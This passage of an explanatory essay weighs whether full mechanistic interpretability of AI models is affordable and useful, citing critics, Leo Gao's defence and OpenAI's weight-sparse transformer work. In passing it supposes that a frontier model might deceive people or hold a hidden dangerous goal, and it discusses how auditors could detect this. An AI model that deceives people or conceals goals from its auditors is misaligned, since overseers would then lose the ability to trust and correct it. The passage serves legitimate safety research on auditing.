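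Other critics doubt that people could use a full decomposition even if they could afford one. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no one can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could explain a model, a far simpler model could do the same work. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. The article recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

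This argument is strong against a short summary of a whole model, but weaker against a large, searchable set of labelled features, which nobody has to read from start to finish. The article's claim that interpretability has produced almost no returns predates the 2026 audits in which Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate its own models. The argument does explain why the effort of reading could remain a problem after compute becomes cheaper.

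Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a piece he describes as his personal opinion. He thinks knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on very different future models. Circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models are often simple enough to understand fully in a day's work. He accepts this approach cannot scale to frontier models, but hopes patterns found in small models will lead to more efficient methods for larger ones.

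OpenAI's paper on that approach, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), calls understanding a frontier model across all its pretraining data "prohibitively expensive". To save compute, it suggests training a sparse model to imitate the frontier model only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those where the frontier model might deceive someone. The compute needed would then depend on how much behaviour the developer chose to cover.

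A commenter on Gao's post argues that narrowing the question may not be enough. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer, which in turn requires understanding the rest of the model. This applies most directly to a claim that a model has no dangerous goal. If an auditor finds such a goal with one dictionary, the finding holds even if other layers remain unexamined. But an auditor who finds nothing must either accept some uncertainty or examine more of the model, which adds to the cost of the audit.
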